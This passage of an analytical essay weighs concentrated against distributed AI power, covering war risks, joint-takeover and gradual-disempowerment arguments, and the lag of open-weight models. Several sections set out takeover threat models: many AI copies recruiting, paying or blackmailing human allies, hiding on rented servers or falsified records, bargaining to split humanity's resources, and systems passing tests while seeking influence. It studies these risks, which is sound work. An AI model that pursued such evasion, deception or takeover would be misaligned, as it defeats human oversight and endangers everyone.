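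They also suggest ways to divide the work between a central body and several companies. A central project could do only the initial training and safety testing, then share models close to its best with several companies that adapt and sell them. Or the companies could stay separate but need a central body's approval to train a much more capable system. Either way, one body would supervise the riskiest step, and several organisations could still notice abuse.

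### War between obedient AIs

Keeping AI in a few hands does not prevent war between those who hold it. Even if every system did exactly what its government wanted, the governments might still have reasons to attack each other.

Bostrom calls one version of this problem "safe first strike". By the mid-1960s, each superpower had nuclear forces that could survive a surprise attack, including missiles on submarines, so neither could expect to be safe by striking first. If a new technology made submarines easy to find, each side might again believe that it had to attack first to survive. Hendrycks and colleagues list ways AI might create this situation, such as revealing submarines, locating mobile missile launchers, or improving missile defence enough to stop retaliation. An honest and perfectly aligned AI military adviser on each side might then recommend an immediate attack.

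In the early 1960s, the United States seriously discussed a preventive attack to cripple China's nuclear programme, but did not go ahead. This is evidence that leaders can be tempted by such attacks and still decide against them.

This danger also gives governments a reason to limit how many states have such weapons. Two armed states form one pair that might go to war, five form ten pairs, and ten form forty-five. Alliances make some of those wars unlikely, but each additional state must still judge the intentions of all the others. The previous section's argument about striking first supports the opposite conclusion, because rivals may attack a country that seems about to get far ahead of them all. A small group of evenly matched states would reduce both dangers, though a sudden advance by one member could upset the balance.

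Some people who expect one side to win hope diplomacy can avoid a war. Amadori and colleagues describe a plan in which a coalition of democracies would stay ahead, then use its lead to press other countries to agree not to build dangerous AI. This depends on the coalition winning and on its rivals accepting its promises before it does. An international project might instead make rivals into partners. Forethought has considered treating AGI as shared commercial infrastructure, an "Intelsat model" named after the international satellite consortium. Its discussion centres on a coalition led by the United States, so China might still see such a project as a threat.

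Preventing terrorism does not prevent war between states and could make it worse. Bostrom notes that the bloodiest wars between states have depended on governments' power to tax, conscript and persuade their own citizens. A state that could watch everyone closely enough to stop every terrorist might also find it easier to fight a long war. Bostrom therefore thinks full protection would require strong global governance as well as domestic policing.

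### Trusting the supervisors and their machines

Supporters of restriction have to assume that the few people in charge will be careful as well as loyal to the public, but rivalry could make even loyal officials reckless. Before the first atomic test, Arthur Compton set the acceptable chance of igniting the atmosphere at three in a million. Hendrycks and colleagues fear that officials racing for superintelligence might accept a 10% or higher risk of losing control, which is over 30,000 times as high. Supervision protects the public only if the supervisors can stop even when continuing seems necessary to win.

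The other assumption is that people can align the systems they supervise. Luisa Rodriguez, introducing a 2025 interview with AI Futures Project founder Daniel Kokotajlo, warns that a handful of superintelligent systems would effectively control everything, and that nobody yet knows how to specify their values. Hendrycks and colleagues think developers can control today's individual systems reasonably well, though imperfectly. They expect people to lose control by default if AI systems begin improving AI at full speed. They would eventually allow that process to proceed slowly, with several countries supervising it and a low tolerance for risk.

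Developing AI more slowly could give researchers time to find and correct mistakes, but secrecy and physical security would not. If developers have a 50% chance of losing control of the first superintelligence, moving the same work into one well-guarded building would not change that.

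## The view that many misaligned AIs could defeat humans together

Supporters of wide distribution rely on a balance of power among many AI systems, while supporters of restriction rely on one among a few states. But a balance among AI systems need not include humans. In the eighteenth century, Russia, Prussia and Austria each feared that another would grow too strong. In 1772 they preserved the balance among themselves by each taking part of Poland, and by 1795 they had taken the rest. In a joint takeover, rival AI systems might similarly keep their balance by dividing up what humans control.

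### Many copies and no bodies

Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell, argues that AIs could defeat humanity even if none was much cleverer than a person. He imagines a system, built around 2036, that can do anything a human working remotely from a computer can do. Training such a system would take far more computing power than running it, so its developer could use the same hardware to run a great many copies. If training takes T units of computing power and one copy needs r units to work for a year, that hardware could support

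T / r

copies for a year each. Using estimates by Cotra, Karnofsky arrives at several hundred million. That is over 100 times the personnel of the American armed forces, and perhaps 5% to 10% of the world's working-age population. The copies could earn money to rent more hardware, and they could look for ways to run more copies on each machine.

These figures are very uncertain. A similar calculation by Davidson and colleagues gave a range of one million to ten billion copies. One million AIs would be about as numerous as a large army, and they would need much better weapons or many human allies to win.

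Lacking bodies would slow the AIs down, but Karnofsky doubts that it would stop them. He asks how worried people should be if a huge population of highly skilled humans on another planet were trying to bring down civilisation using only the internet. AIs could get people to act for them through payment, deception or blackmail, or by honestly promising to treat their helpers better after a takeover. By the time they attempted one, they might also be operating robots and military drones for their owners.

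The AIs' main weakness would be that people can switch off the servers they run on. They would need somewhere safe to run, such as a data centre that a human ally rents in his own name. Alternatively, they could falsify a company's records so that its machines seemed to be doing ordinary work. From there they could develop weapons and recruit more allies, while avoiding isolated attacks that were bound to fail. Each step could go wrong, since a bank or an electricity supplier might notice something odd. Karnofsky offers these as examples of how a takeover could work, and his case doesn't depend on any one of them.

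He also does not think building fewer AIs would clearly help. If there were only a few, one that escaped could copy itself widely and face little competition for server space.

Karnofsky answers the balance-of-power objection by arguing that if AIs want something different from humans and are willing to coordinate, the outcome depends on their combined numbers and resources compared with humanity's. In that case, ten evenly matched AI companies would protect people no better than one. However, he assumes the AIs are willing to coordinate, so he shows what united AIs could do but leaves open whether rival systems would unite.

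### Dividing what humans hold

Rival AIs could work together against humans even if they have different goals. If one AI's goal is to make paperclips and another's is to make staplers, both could use the land, energy and factories that humans now control. They could agree to take these resources and split them.

Whether the bargain is worthwhile depends on what the AIs would have without it. Let k be the share of the world's resources that the conspiring AIs expect to keep if they stay peaceful, p the chance that a joint attack succeeds, and c the fraction of all resources that the fighting destroys. Suppose that a failed attack leaves them with nothing, and that each AI values resources in proportion to their quantity. Then some division of the spoils makes every conspirator better off when

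p × (1 − c) > k

With the invented values p = 0.7 and c = 0.2, the left side is 0.56. The AIs gain by attacking if they would otherwise keep 40% of the world's resources, but not if they would keep 60%. If they expect people to shut them down anyway, k is close to zero, so attacking is worthwhile even with a low chance of success.

The full argument for a joint takeover has six premises:

1. Most of the powerful AI systems are misaligned, and human control stands in the way of what they want. This is false if training succeeds in many of them, or if their goals are modest enough to achieve within the law.
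2. Together, they could defeat humans and any AIs that stayed loyal. People might prevent this by keeping weapons, electricity and chip production under their own control.
3. Each system expects more from its share of the spoils than from peace. Profitable trade, fear of defeat or a trained reluctance to harm people could make peace the better choice.
4. The systems can find one another and agree on terms in secret. But a loyal AI could pose as a conspirator, and a single informer could expose the plan.
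5. Each system can trust the others to keep the agreement. No human court would enforce it, and a system that struck its partners first might take everything.
6. Humans cannot buy off enough of the conspirators. They could break up the alliance by offering some of its members a better deal.

If each of the six premises had a 70% chance of being true given that the earlier ones were (an illustrative figure), the chance that all six were true would be about 12% (0.7⁶). Someone who expects a joint takeover therefore needs to be quite confident in every premise.

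Finding and trusting partners are probably the hardest steps to judge. Bales thinks cooperation depends partly on whether AIs can make reliable deals with one another more easily than with people. He describes a coalition that signs a binding contract to seize control and use it for every member's goals. If winning were easy enough, such a contract might tempt even systems with limited aims, though he notes that the scenario assumes a great deal about their power and coordination. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 coordinated, but they belonged to one developer and didn't need to bargain across rival goals.

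### When AIs gain power without humans losing it

Even if AIs succeeded in gaining power, people would not necessarily lose it. Bales distinguishes power over others from the power to do things. An AI that can illegitimately make people obey it has taken power from them. But a researcher who cures cancer gains wealth and influence and also gives patients more power over their own lives. The usual argument that AIs will seek power is that money and technology help with almost any goal. This argument concerns the power to do things, so it doesn't by itself show that humans would be disempowered.

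AIs might take control of people to use their labour or to stop them interfering. Bales argues that this would require AI abilities to fall within a "Goldilocks zone", strong enough to overpower humans but weak enough to benefit from human work or fear human resistance. AIs far above the zone would have little reason to control people, but they might still take the land and energy that people need to live.

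How much the AIs took would depend on their goals and their number. A system whose goal is to give good advice on one share purchase in the next minute needs very little, unlike a trading program whose goal is to keep making more money. But Bales points out that many AIs with modest needs could together leave people without enough, as a plague of locusts can strip a region bare. Neither this nor gradual disempowerment would require the AIs to conspire.

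AIs might also gain nearly all power without ruining human life. In one of Bales's examples, humans keep most of Earth's resources while AIs build a civilisation across the rest of the galaxy. People could live well, but they would have no say in most of what happened. Bales considers the case for the most radical forms of disempowerment speculative and is sceptical of an AI takeover.

### Why rivals might fight too soon

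Some sceptics expect misaligned AIs to be as hostile to one another as to humanity. An AI that wants to turn the universe into paperclips would get nothing it wants if one that wants staplers won. It would also have reason to fear being replaced, because developers regularly update software and a new version might have slightly different goals.

Suppose an AI must first defeat humanity and then fight every other AI for control, with all contenders equally likely to win. Let P be its chance of defeating humanity and N the number of contenders, including itself. Its chance of ending up in control is

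P / N

Suppose P starts at 1% and N at 1. If P doubles every year while N grows by half, the AI's overall chance after six years is 64% ÷ 11.4, or about 5.6%, so it does better to wait. But if P grows by half every year while N doubles, its chance after three years is 3.4% ÷ 8, or about 0.4%, so it does best to attack immediately, even though it would almost certainly fail.

A world full of such AIs would produce a stream of failed attacks, each giving people a warning and a chance to improve their defences. The AIs would also have reasons to inform on one another, because exposing a rival would win human trust and remove a competitor. If one came close to victory, the others might help humans stop it. On this view, a long, quiet conspiracy is unlikely.

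The reasoning depends on AIs fighting over the spoils when they could share them. If two equal rivals fight and destroy a fifth of everything, each can expect 0.5 × 0.8 = 40% of the original total, compared with 50% if they split it peacefully. They therefore have good reason to avoid a fight unless striking first gives one of them a large advantage, or neither can trust the other's promises. A group that shared knowledge and punished defectors might also raise P faster than new rivals appeared, which would make waiting worthwhile.

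Warnings help only if people interpret them correctly. A patient AI might provoke a rival into a limited attack so that frightened governments would block new AI projects but keep using the systems that seemed safe. And if the early attacks came from badly designed systems, people might take each failure as proof that AIs are easy to defeat.

### Trade as an alternative to war

AIs that could not be sure of winning might prefer to do business with people. A law professor and a philosopher, Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, argue that current law discourages this. AI systems are property, so an owner can delete or retrain a misaligned one whenever it likes. The AI therefore has a reason to attack first, and humans, knowing that, have even more reason to shut it down. They model the conflict with these invented payoffs:

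| | Humans attack | Humans leave AIs alone |
|---|---|---|
| AIs attack | 1,000 each | AIs 5,000, humans 0 |
| AIs leave humans alone | AIs 0, humans 5,000 | 3,000 each |

Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, so both attack and get 1,000 each, although peace would have given them 3,000. This is a prisoner's dilemma, a situation in which each side's best choice leaves both worse off.

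Salib and Goldstein would give AIs the right to make contracts, own property and sue for damages. A contract between humans and AIs not to destroy each other would be worthless, because after a successful attack there might be no court left to enforce it. But courts can enforce small deals, such as an AI designing a vaccine in exchange for computing time to use as it wishes. In the model, each deal gives each side a payoff of 3, so after 1,667 deals each has earned 5,001, slightly more than from a successful surprise attack. Fines could also deter an AI with property to lose. These rights would raise k in the earlier inequality.

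Salib and Goldstein think giving AIs only a right not to be deleted would work less well. It would benefit AIs only by making humans worse off, so AIs would expect people to revoke it.

Trade beats attack only if both sides expect it to last. Salib and Goldstein leave out discounting, which means giving less weight to later gains, and say that including it would generally just require more deals. But if an AI heavily discounts the future, no number of deals is enough. Suppose there is a chance e after each deal that trade ends for good. The expected total gain from trade is then 3 / e, which exceeds the 5,000 needed to beat attack only if e is below 0.06%. With one deal a day, the chance that trade ends within a year must be below about 20%. An AI that expected its owner to replace it next year would do better to attack.

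Each side also has to trust the other not to attack. A side that is sure the other will attack gets 1,000 by attacking and nothing by trading, so war remains a stable outcome even with contract rights. If continued trade is worth 6,000 to each side, trading is better only if the chance that the other side attacks is below one half.

The proposal depends above all on people having something to sell. Salib and Goldstein hope that human labour will stay valuable even if AIs become better at every task, because an AI's time might be worth too much to spend on less valuable work. They concede that if human work becomes worthless to AIs, seizing people's resources will again be the AIs' best strategy. The proposal is therefore meant for moderately powerful AIs, which cannot be sure of defeating humanity.

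The model also treats all AIs as a single player, so it leaves out an important problem in a multipolar world, where AIs could trade with each other and do without humans. Bales cites research finding that trade between two countries makes war between them less likely, while trade with many countries can make it more likely by reducing each country's dependence on any one partner. If the same is true of AIs, spreading AI power could weaken the protection that trade gives humans.

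Other defenders of peaceful trade rely less on human labour. They argue that people could live on investments and pensions, and that AIs might respect human property because they would want newer AIs to respect theirs. Well-run societies do not confiscate the savings of everyone over eighty, partly because younger people expect to grow old. AIs would have a similar reason to keep property secure, but they could agree on rules that protected only AIs.

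### If alignment fails everywhere, or only in some systems

If every powerful AI is misaligned, people will have none they can trust, even if the AIs are divided among a hundred companies. Humans would have to hope that the AIs quarrelled, revealed their intentions or decided that peace served them better. Keeping AI under the control of a few actors would have the same weakness, as in Cotra's example of American and Chinese military AIs that cooperate against both governments.

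If only some AIs are misaligned, people would have other powerful AIs to help them. These could search for conspirators, pretend to join them, and guard servers and weapons. Bales notes that even AIs that are less advanced could reduce an attacker's advantage over people.

Loyal AIs would make a successful takeover less likely, but they might not prevent attempts, because a weak conspiracy has little to lose. If its members would keep only 5% of the world's resources in peace, an attack with a 10% chance of victory would be worthwhile even if the fighting destroyed a fifth of everything (0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08, or 8%). The loyal systems would have to stop such attacks before they did irreversible harm, for example by releasing a pathogen.

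Having more developers reduces the risk of a joint AI takeover only if some of their systems stay aligned when others do not. If all the developers use the same flawed training method, their systems might all be misaligned.

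## The view that competition itself can push humans aside

Gradual disempowerment, unlike a joint takeover, does not require AI systems that act against people. Companies, armies and governments would hand work to AI because their rivals were doing so, until few important decisions were left to humans. More competitors would increase this pressure, so spreading AI power could speed up the loss of human control.

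### Getting what you measure

Paul Christiano's *What failure looks like* (2019) argues that AI can learn by trial and error only when results can be measured quickly. An AI can try thousands of ways to get Bob to vote for Alice and see which ones work, but it cannot test in the same way whether electing Alice would lead to the kind of society Bob wants. As AI improves, institutions therefore get much better at reaching measurable goals but only slightly better at reaching the goals behind them. Police forces might reduce reported crime by suppressing complaints. Investors might own ever more profitable companies while their advisers trick them into thinking their money is changing the world.

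People would correct the worst of these failures for a while, but eventually the system would become too complicated for them to understand. A country that slowed down would quickly fall behind economically and militarily. Many people would also be getting richer, so even well-informed observers would disagree about whether anything had gone wrong.

In the second half of the essay, some AI systems seek influence for its own sake. Behaving well is a good way to gain influence, so they pass the same tests as honest systems. They stay useful until a war or a serious cyberattack sets off more failures than people can recover from. That ending is close to a joint takeover. Christiano describes what happens if researchers fail at intent alignment, which means building AI that tries to do what its operators want. In his account, competition mainly explains why people keep using systems they have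 reason to distrust.

### The production web

Andrew Critch gives competition a larger role in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021). His main story begins with software that analyzes a company's cash flow, messages and working relationships to advise its managers, who soon let it run their staff directly. Companies that refuse to use it fall behind. The most automated companies negotiate fastest, so they trade more and more with each other. Together they supply materials, electricity and buildings, and their robots can make almost anything, so eventually they need nothing from outside. Critch calls this network the production web. Within a few years, software and robots replace nearly all its workers, who leave with generous payments.

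Goods become very cheap, so few people complain. The companies find banks too slow and switch to digital currencies, which leaves regulators without records to audit. Competition law is little help because it is based on harm to consumers, who seem to be better off. Even board members cannot tell whether the companies still serve people or merely keep them content. By the time everyone agrees that the companies' aims are incompatible with human survival, people depend on the companies for basic needs and cannot shut them down. The companies gradually use up or destroy farmland, drinking water and oxygen, which machines do not need.

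Critch then changes the details, but the ending stays the same. In one version, AI replaces engineers before managers. In another, the banks keep up by automating themselves, and countries with strict rules either relax them or lose importance. Critch calls this kind of process a robust agent-agnostic process. It is robust because it keeps heading for the same outcome when someone disturbs part of it, and agent-agnostic because it does not depend on who carries out which step. His example is a group walking to a restaurant. If one person wanders off, the others keep going and the straggler catches up, and it hardly matters who walks in front. In the production web, competition keeps the process going. If one company holds back, another takes its customers, so removing any single participant does not change the outcome.

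Aligning or closing one company would therefore not be enough. Critch wants AI systems to have strong preferences against marginalising humans, and he wants to reduce the competitive pressure on the people who use them. He does not think every competitive process is harmful. For example, he supports a proposal for providers of AI regulation to compete with each other, which might help rules keep up with technology.

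A reader objected that the story assumes too much efficiency. Large, inefficient companies can survive for years, and customers may turn against businesses that replace people. These frictions would slow the process and give governments time to respond, but would not stop it if the slower companies eventually lost anyway.

### Would an aligned company abandon its owners?

Christiano thought the story left out a crucial step. He argued that if a company's AI does what its shareholders want, it will automate, trade with other automated companies and reinvest most of its profits, as the production web does, but it will still pay its owners when they ask. If food or clean water runs short, it will work as hard to secure them as it once did to build factories. It will also warn the board about where things are heading. Christiano considered an AI that does none of this misaligned, so he would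 fix the problem with better alignment.

Critch answered that boards would loosen their own control. In his scenario, an automated chief executive at first checks in with its board regularly. The meetings slow the company down, so the board tells it to act without them, even after it warns that its decisions will match the board's wishes less closely. Every board wishes the others would stop, but they fail to reach an agreement, and competition law may hinder one. The boards collectively give up control even though each AI has followed its instructions.

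Critch also treats alignment as a matter of degree. If a system keeps 99.99% of its faithfulness at each of a million steps, almost nothing remains at the end (0.9999^1,000,000 ≈ 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴). The calculation assumes that errors multiply and nobody corrects them, so it doesn't apply to a system that notices and reverses its own mistakes.

Christiano replied that an AI that stays faithful only under constant supervision is a central example of what alignment research tries to prevent. The two men therefore disagree partly about what to call the problem. They also disagree about how much growth a company gives up by continuing to serve people. Let c be the fraction by which serving people slows a company's growth rate, and G the factor by which the rest of the economy grows in the meantime. The company's share of the economy then shrinks to

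G^(−c)

of what it was. Christiano imagined an average owner who reinvests 99% of income and another who reinvests 95%, which makes c about 4%. After the economy has grown 10,000-fold, the second owner still has about 69% of the original share. (Christiano's own rough estimate was about half.) But if c is 50%, only about 1% is left.

Critch agreed that supporting humans would take very few resources in the long run. In his story, the main disadvantage comes from waiting for human approval, because a company that waits loses deals to companies that do not. Christiano's calculation covers what owners consume but leaves out the time they take to decide. It addresses Critch's concern only if people can trust AI systems to act quickly without supervision. Christiano also asked why production companies in rival countries would cooperate with each other better than the countries themselves. Critch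 suggested that two monopolies might agree to charge each other less, but he did not work out an example in detail.

Another participant in the exchange argued that governments could stop such a race. A few great powers and their allies control a large part of the world economy. If honest AI advisers warned their leaders of approaching extinction, the leaders would be few enough to reach a deal and in a strong enough position to slow down. A deal would be much harder to reach if AI let small companies and countries match the great powers before the leaders acted. Anyone who relies on this answer to Critch therefore has a reason to oppose spreading the most capable AI widely.

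Even if Christiano is right, his argument covers only the people whom the AI serves. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025) simulates grid worlds in which an AI assistant helps one person while a bystander shares the space. When the assistant could intervene directly and tried to infer and pursue its user's goal, the bystander lost power in 96% of the generated settings. When it tried instead to maximise its user's empowerment (roughly, the range of things the user could bring about), the figure was 27%. More capable assistants did not always do more harm. The experiment shows that an AI can serve its user and still take power from someone else, though a small grid is very different from an economy.

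### Why institutions have needed people

Kulveit and colleagues give the most detailed account of how whole societies might lose control, in a position paper presented at the International Conference on Machine Learning in July 2025. A position paper is a format for arguing a case. They distinguish two ways people keep institutions on their side. People act deliberately, for example by voting, striking or boycotting a company. Institutions also have to look after people because they depend on people's work and cooperation. Kulveit and colleagues think the importance of this dependence is easy to miss because every society has had it.

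In the American economy, consumer spending makes up around 70% of output, and workers have received around 60% of national income for over a century. Companies make what people want because people can pay for it, and most people earn that money through work that companies need. If AI does the work, people lose the wages that give companies a reason to make what they want. Employers would have strong reasons to switch, since AI can be copied cheaply and doesn't sleep. Governments also tax wages and regulate working conditions, but impose few similar costs on AI. Expecting automation can also make it happen sooner. If students stop training as translators because they expect AI to take the jobs, employers will find fewer good translators and turn to AI earlier.

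People might get no early warning from wages. In a simplified model that Kulveit and colleagues base on work by the economists Korinek and Suh, wages rise at first as automation spreads, then collapse before it is complete. Afterwards, people might still live well on investments or state payments while controlling a shrinking share of the economy. In a worse case, AI-run businesses would outbid them for land and energy, making even necessities unaffordable.

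Culture has depended on people too, because ideas and customs needed human minds to spread. Harmful ideologies could do terrible damage, but those that ruined their followers tended to disappear with them. Once AI systems write, select and pass on ideas, an idea could spread without benefiting humans. Kulveit and colleagues give a small early example in "Sydney", the moody and sometimes hostile personality that Microsoft's Bing chatbot displayed in 2023. News stories and posts about Sydney entered the training data of later models, and users could make an unrelated company's model behave similarly with a few lines of text. Sydney did little harm, but it spread partly because AI systems could easily reproduce it.

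States have needed taxpayers, soldiers and officials. Rulers paid for schools and extended political rights partly because they wanted skilled workers and motivated armies. Governments that live on oil revenue depend less on their citizens and can more easily ignore them. Taxes on AI profits could put any government in that position, and automated police could replace the officers who might refuse an order. Elections might continue while politicians relied on AI to propose laws, draft them and explain what they meant.

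*Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) argues that institutions could remove people from decision-making without ill will. Once AI allocates public money very quickly, human deliberation looks like an expensive delay, and cutting it seems rational. If officials then lose the ability to challenge the AI's decisions, the change may become irreversible.

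### Why one institution may not rescue another

Kulveit and colleagues argue that influence between institutions can work against the public, even though people might hope to use the state to protect the economy, or culture to protect the state. Tobacco companies, for instance, spent decades using their wealth to shape government policy and public attitudes. A company that profits from replacing people could likewise pay for campaigns to make replacement legal and respectable, then use its new profits to pay for more campaigns.

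Measures that protect people's influence in one area can also weaken it in another. If a government taxes AI companies and gives every citizen an income, people can still buy what they need, but they come to depend on a government that no longer depends on their taxes. If the government regulates AI-made media to protect citizens from manipulation, it gains power over what voters believe. Giving voters more power over the government helps only if AI-made media have not already distorted what voters want.

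A country that keeps people in charge at some economic cost may fall behind competing countries that do not, so Kulveit and colleagues expect most limits on AI's influence to work only temporarily. They suggest mandatory human oversight, higher taxes on AI revenue, faster democratic procedures and AI delegates that represent individuals. They acknowledge that nobody has a concrete and plausible plan for preventing gradual disempowerment, and they think aligning individual AI systems would not be enough.

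### How well the argument holds up

Some critics accept that AI could weaken ordinary people but doubt that humans as a group would lose power. One argued that people would keep power if AIs do not tell their owners outrageous lies, if AIs do not gain strong property rights before people have good reason to trust them, and if there is no global war. Shareholders could then still redirect their companies, and politicians could still abandon policies with obviously terrible results. Shareholders already understand little of what their companies do, yet shares remain among the best investments.

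A co-author of *Gradual Disempowerment* replied that companies can manipulate people without lying, and that a chief executive who notices a harm cannot end it while every competitor is causing it too. The co-author also expected AIs to gain decision-making power in practice without formal rights. The critic is right that the paper never explains very concretely how rich and well-informed owners would lose everything. But in the critic's own preferred scenario, power is concentrated in a few people, so most of humanity would still have lost its say.

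The comparison with oil states partly supports the argument about governments, but there are exceptions, such as Norway. It was an established democracy before it found large oil fields in 1969, and it has remained one. That suggests strong institutions can survive large revenues that citizens did not earn. However, Norway still needs its citizens as workers, taxpayers and soldiers, so it has not faced the full change that Kulveit and colleagues describe.

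Another criticism is that Kulveit and colleagues start from institutions that serve people fairly well, when these may already be failing. The political scientists Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page examined 1,779 American policy questions from 1981 to 2002 and found that when most citizens disagreed with economic elites or organised interests, the citizens generally lost. The proportion of American adults at the lowest levels of literacy rose from 19% to 28% between 2017 and 2023. If voters and governments already struggle to recognise and correct problems, they may have less time to respond to AI than the theory implies.

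Gilens and Page's findings also raise a doubt about the theory itself. The American state needed its citizens' work and taxes throughout the years they studied, yet majorities often failed to get their way. Being needed may therefore give people less political influence than Kulveit and colleagues suppose, in which case people would also lose less influence by no longer being needed.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) notes that accounts of gradual disempowerment share the assumption that AI progress will continue uninterrupted. A financial crash, a war or a popular revolt could interrupt that progress. Such a shock might give people a chance to regain control, or it might make governments automate faster in the hope of recovering.

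Researchers have begun to define the loss of control more exactly, starting with individuals. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) models one person with an AI adviser and measures the person's disempowerment at time t as

Dis(t) = V(alone) − E[V(t)]

Here V(alone) is what the person could have achieved without an adviser, and E[V(t)] is the expected value of what they go on to achieve with one. Both are measured by the person's original goals. Under the model's assumptions, as the adviser's influence grows, the person can secure less by ignoring its messages, even if their goals never change.

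*Who's in Charge?* (2026) looks at how people use language models in practice. It distinguishes deference from what it calls situational disempowerment, in which relying on AI leaves someone with, for example, a distorted picture of reality or value judgements that are not authentically their own. A patient who follows sound medical advice has deferred without being disempowered. Society would be in danger if teams of humans and AIs outcompeted people working alone, even though the teams' decisions reflected human values poorly.

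These studies concern individuals, so they cannot show whether a society is losing control. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) argues that gradual disempowerment still needs a formal framework that clearly defines it, even within military AI. Kulveit and colleagues propose tracking AI's share of national output, the proportion of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI, and the complexity of new laws. They have not yet identified what level of any of these measures would signal a serious loss of influence. Without such thresholds, it will be hard to distinguish a country that uses AI well from one that is slowly losing control to it.

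### Which ways of spreading power survive

If this view is right, adding more AI developers and AI-run companies does not protect people and may make things worse. More competition leaves each one less time to wait for human approval, and more of them must sign any voluntary agreement to keep people in charge. If, for illustration, each company independently had a 95% chance of keeping such an agreement, the chance that all of them kept it would be about 77% with five companies (0.95⁵) and about 8% with fifty (0.95⁵⁰).

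Wider access to AI has a similar weakness. An open-weight model gives small businesses the same tools as large ones, but both can use it to replace their staff. A personal AI assistant may make its user more capable without giving any employer or government a reason to need that person. AI systems that monitor one another might catch those that disobey, but people can lose control through competition even when every AI follows its instructions.

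The argument does not clearly favour a monopoly either. A single world government would have no foreign rivals, but it could still replace officials with AI to save money and replace soldiers with AI to reduce the risk of rebellion.

Wide ownership of AI companies is a more promising safeguard. If nearly everyone owned a meaningful share, companies that faithfully served their shareholders would be serving nearly everyone. But ownership alone may not preserve power. Kulveit and colleagues cite the English landed aristocracy, which began the industrial revolution rich and powerful but still lost influence to entrepreneurs. Owners could also be misled, like the investors Christiano describes, and lose control while keeping their shares.

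Political rights also remain valuable if people can enforce them without relying on the government's goodwill. For example, a law could require judges and police officers to be human, so that a government would still need people who could refuse its orders. Hendrycks and colleagues propose that citizens hold keys to computing power, which would combine ownership with this kind of leverage.

How long a country could keep such protections on its own depends on how much they slow its growth. If they slowed it as little as in Christiano's example, the country could keep them even while its rivals grew enormously. If they halved its growth rate, it would need its rivals to adopt the same protections.

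## How far ahead the leading developers are, and whether leads last

The case for spreading AI power depends on rivals staying close to the leader, because a developer several years behind could not inspect or resist the leader's systems. Among models that the public can use, the best followers have mostly been three to ten months behind since 2023. Whether that is close enough depends on how fast AI improves and on what the leaders keep private.

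### How researchers measure a lag

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines results from many benchmarks (standard tests) into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. By this measure, the best open-weight model trailed the world's best model by an average of four months between 1 January and 28 May 2026. Epoch calculated the lag for each day by finding the last date on which the world's best model was not clearly better than the best open-weight model available that day. Its previous estimate of the lag, for January 2023 to October 2025, was three months.

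The estimated lag depends heavily on what "clearly better" means. The researchers recalculated the scores many times from random resamples of the benchmark results and used a generous test, counting an open model as having caught up if it came out ahead in at least 5% of the recalculations. When they required the open model's main score to be higher, the lag rose to six months.

In an analysis with data up to about December 2025, Epoch AI put Chinese models seven months behind American ones on average, with gaps ranging from four to 14 months. The 14-month gap arose because no Chinese model passed GPT-4, released in March 2023, until May 2024. Nearly all the leading Chinese models are open-weight, but open models in general were three months behind over almost the same period. Part of the reason for the difference is probably that the analysis of Chinese models used a stricter test, which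 treated two models as equal only if their scores were within one point. The best early open models also came from outside China. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, finds that Chinese open models have done about as well as open models in general since July 2024, but were notably further behind before then.

That analysis also found that open models were about four to six months behind on public benchmarks, but eight to ten months behind on private ones, whose questions are not publicly available. Developers of open models may be training on the public questions, or tuning their models to do well on them. Some of the difference could also come from how the models are tested. Testers often run open models through outside hosting companies to keep the questions secret, and faulty hosting can lower the scores. OpenAI also funded one of the private benchmarks and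 has access to most of its problems.

### Looking backward and looking forward

The same scores can give two different values for a lag. In April 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot released the open-weight model Kimi K2.6, which scored 151.6 on Epoch AI's index. Closed models had passed that level in November 2025, when Google released Gemini 3 Pro, which scored 153.5. Measured backward from April, the open model was five months behind.

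Now suppose that someone in August 2025, when OpenAI released GPT-5 (150.0), had asked how soon an open model would match it. GLM-5.1, another Chinese model, fell just short in early April 2026 with 149.9, and Kimi K2.6 succeeded two weeks later. Looking forward from August, the answer was more than eight months. The two answers differ because the best closed score hardly moved between August and November. (The scores have margins of error of several points, so the exact dates should not be taken too seriously.)

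Anyone planning ahead wants to know how long followers will take to catch up with today's leading models, but nobody can know until it happens. Averaging the recent gaps that have already closed would give too low a figure, because the gaps that take longest to close are still open. *How far behind are open models?* therefore dates each gap to when an open model closed it. By that measure, the gap was smallest in January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1, and it had grown since.

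Extending a trend line is no more reliable. In *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026* (June 2026), Dborin fitted a line to the shrinking lag on an index from the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis, and the line reached zero on 3 December. Dborin warned that this was only one index, and that the average lag across 18 of the company's benchmarks had stayed at just under five months.

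In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) used another Artificial Analysis index, designed for comparisons over time, and found that on 3 December the best open model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open model, was 177 days behind. Kimi K3.1 Pro had been 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on 4 November, and the lag grows by a day every day until somebody releases a better open model.

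### Why points and months can disagree

From January to May 2026 the best open model was on average 8 points below the best closed one on Epoch's index. According to Epoch AI, the top score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when the first reasoning models appeared. At that rate, 8 points should take

8 / 14 × 12 ≈ 7 months

but the measured lag was four months. The generous test for catching up accounts for some of the difference. The rest can come from uneven progress, since a single large release can add several points overnight without making the follower's last model any older.

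The same lead can also look large or small depending on the index. On the index that Raschka used, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 368 and Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337, a lead of about 9%. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reports that the same two models scored 65 and 47 on Artificial Analysis's main index, a lead of about 38%. Neither percentage measures how much more capable one model is than the other, because a point on an index doesn't correspond to a fixed amount of work done or power gained.

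### Hacking skills show the lag more starkly

General scores can hide a gap in the abilities that would matter most in a struggle for control. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models on hacking. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that open models were four to seven months behind the frontier in July 2026, compared with six to ten months for models released between January and September 2025.

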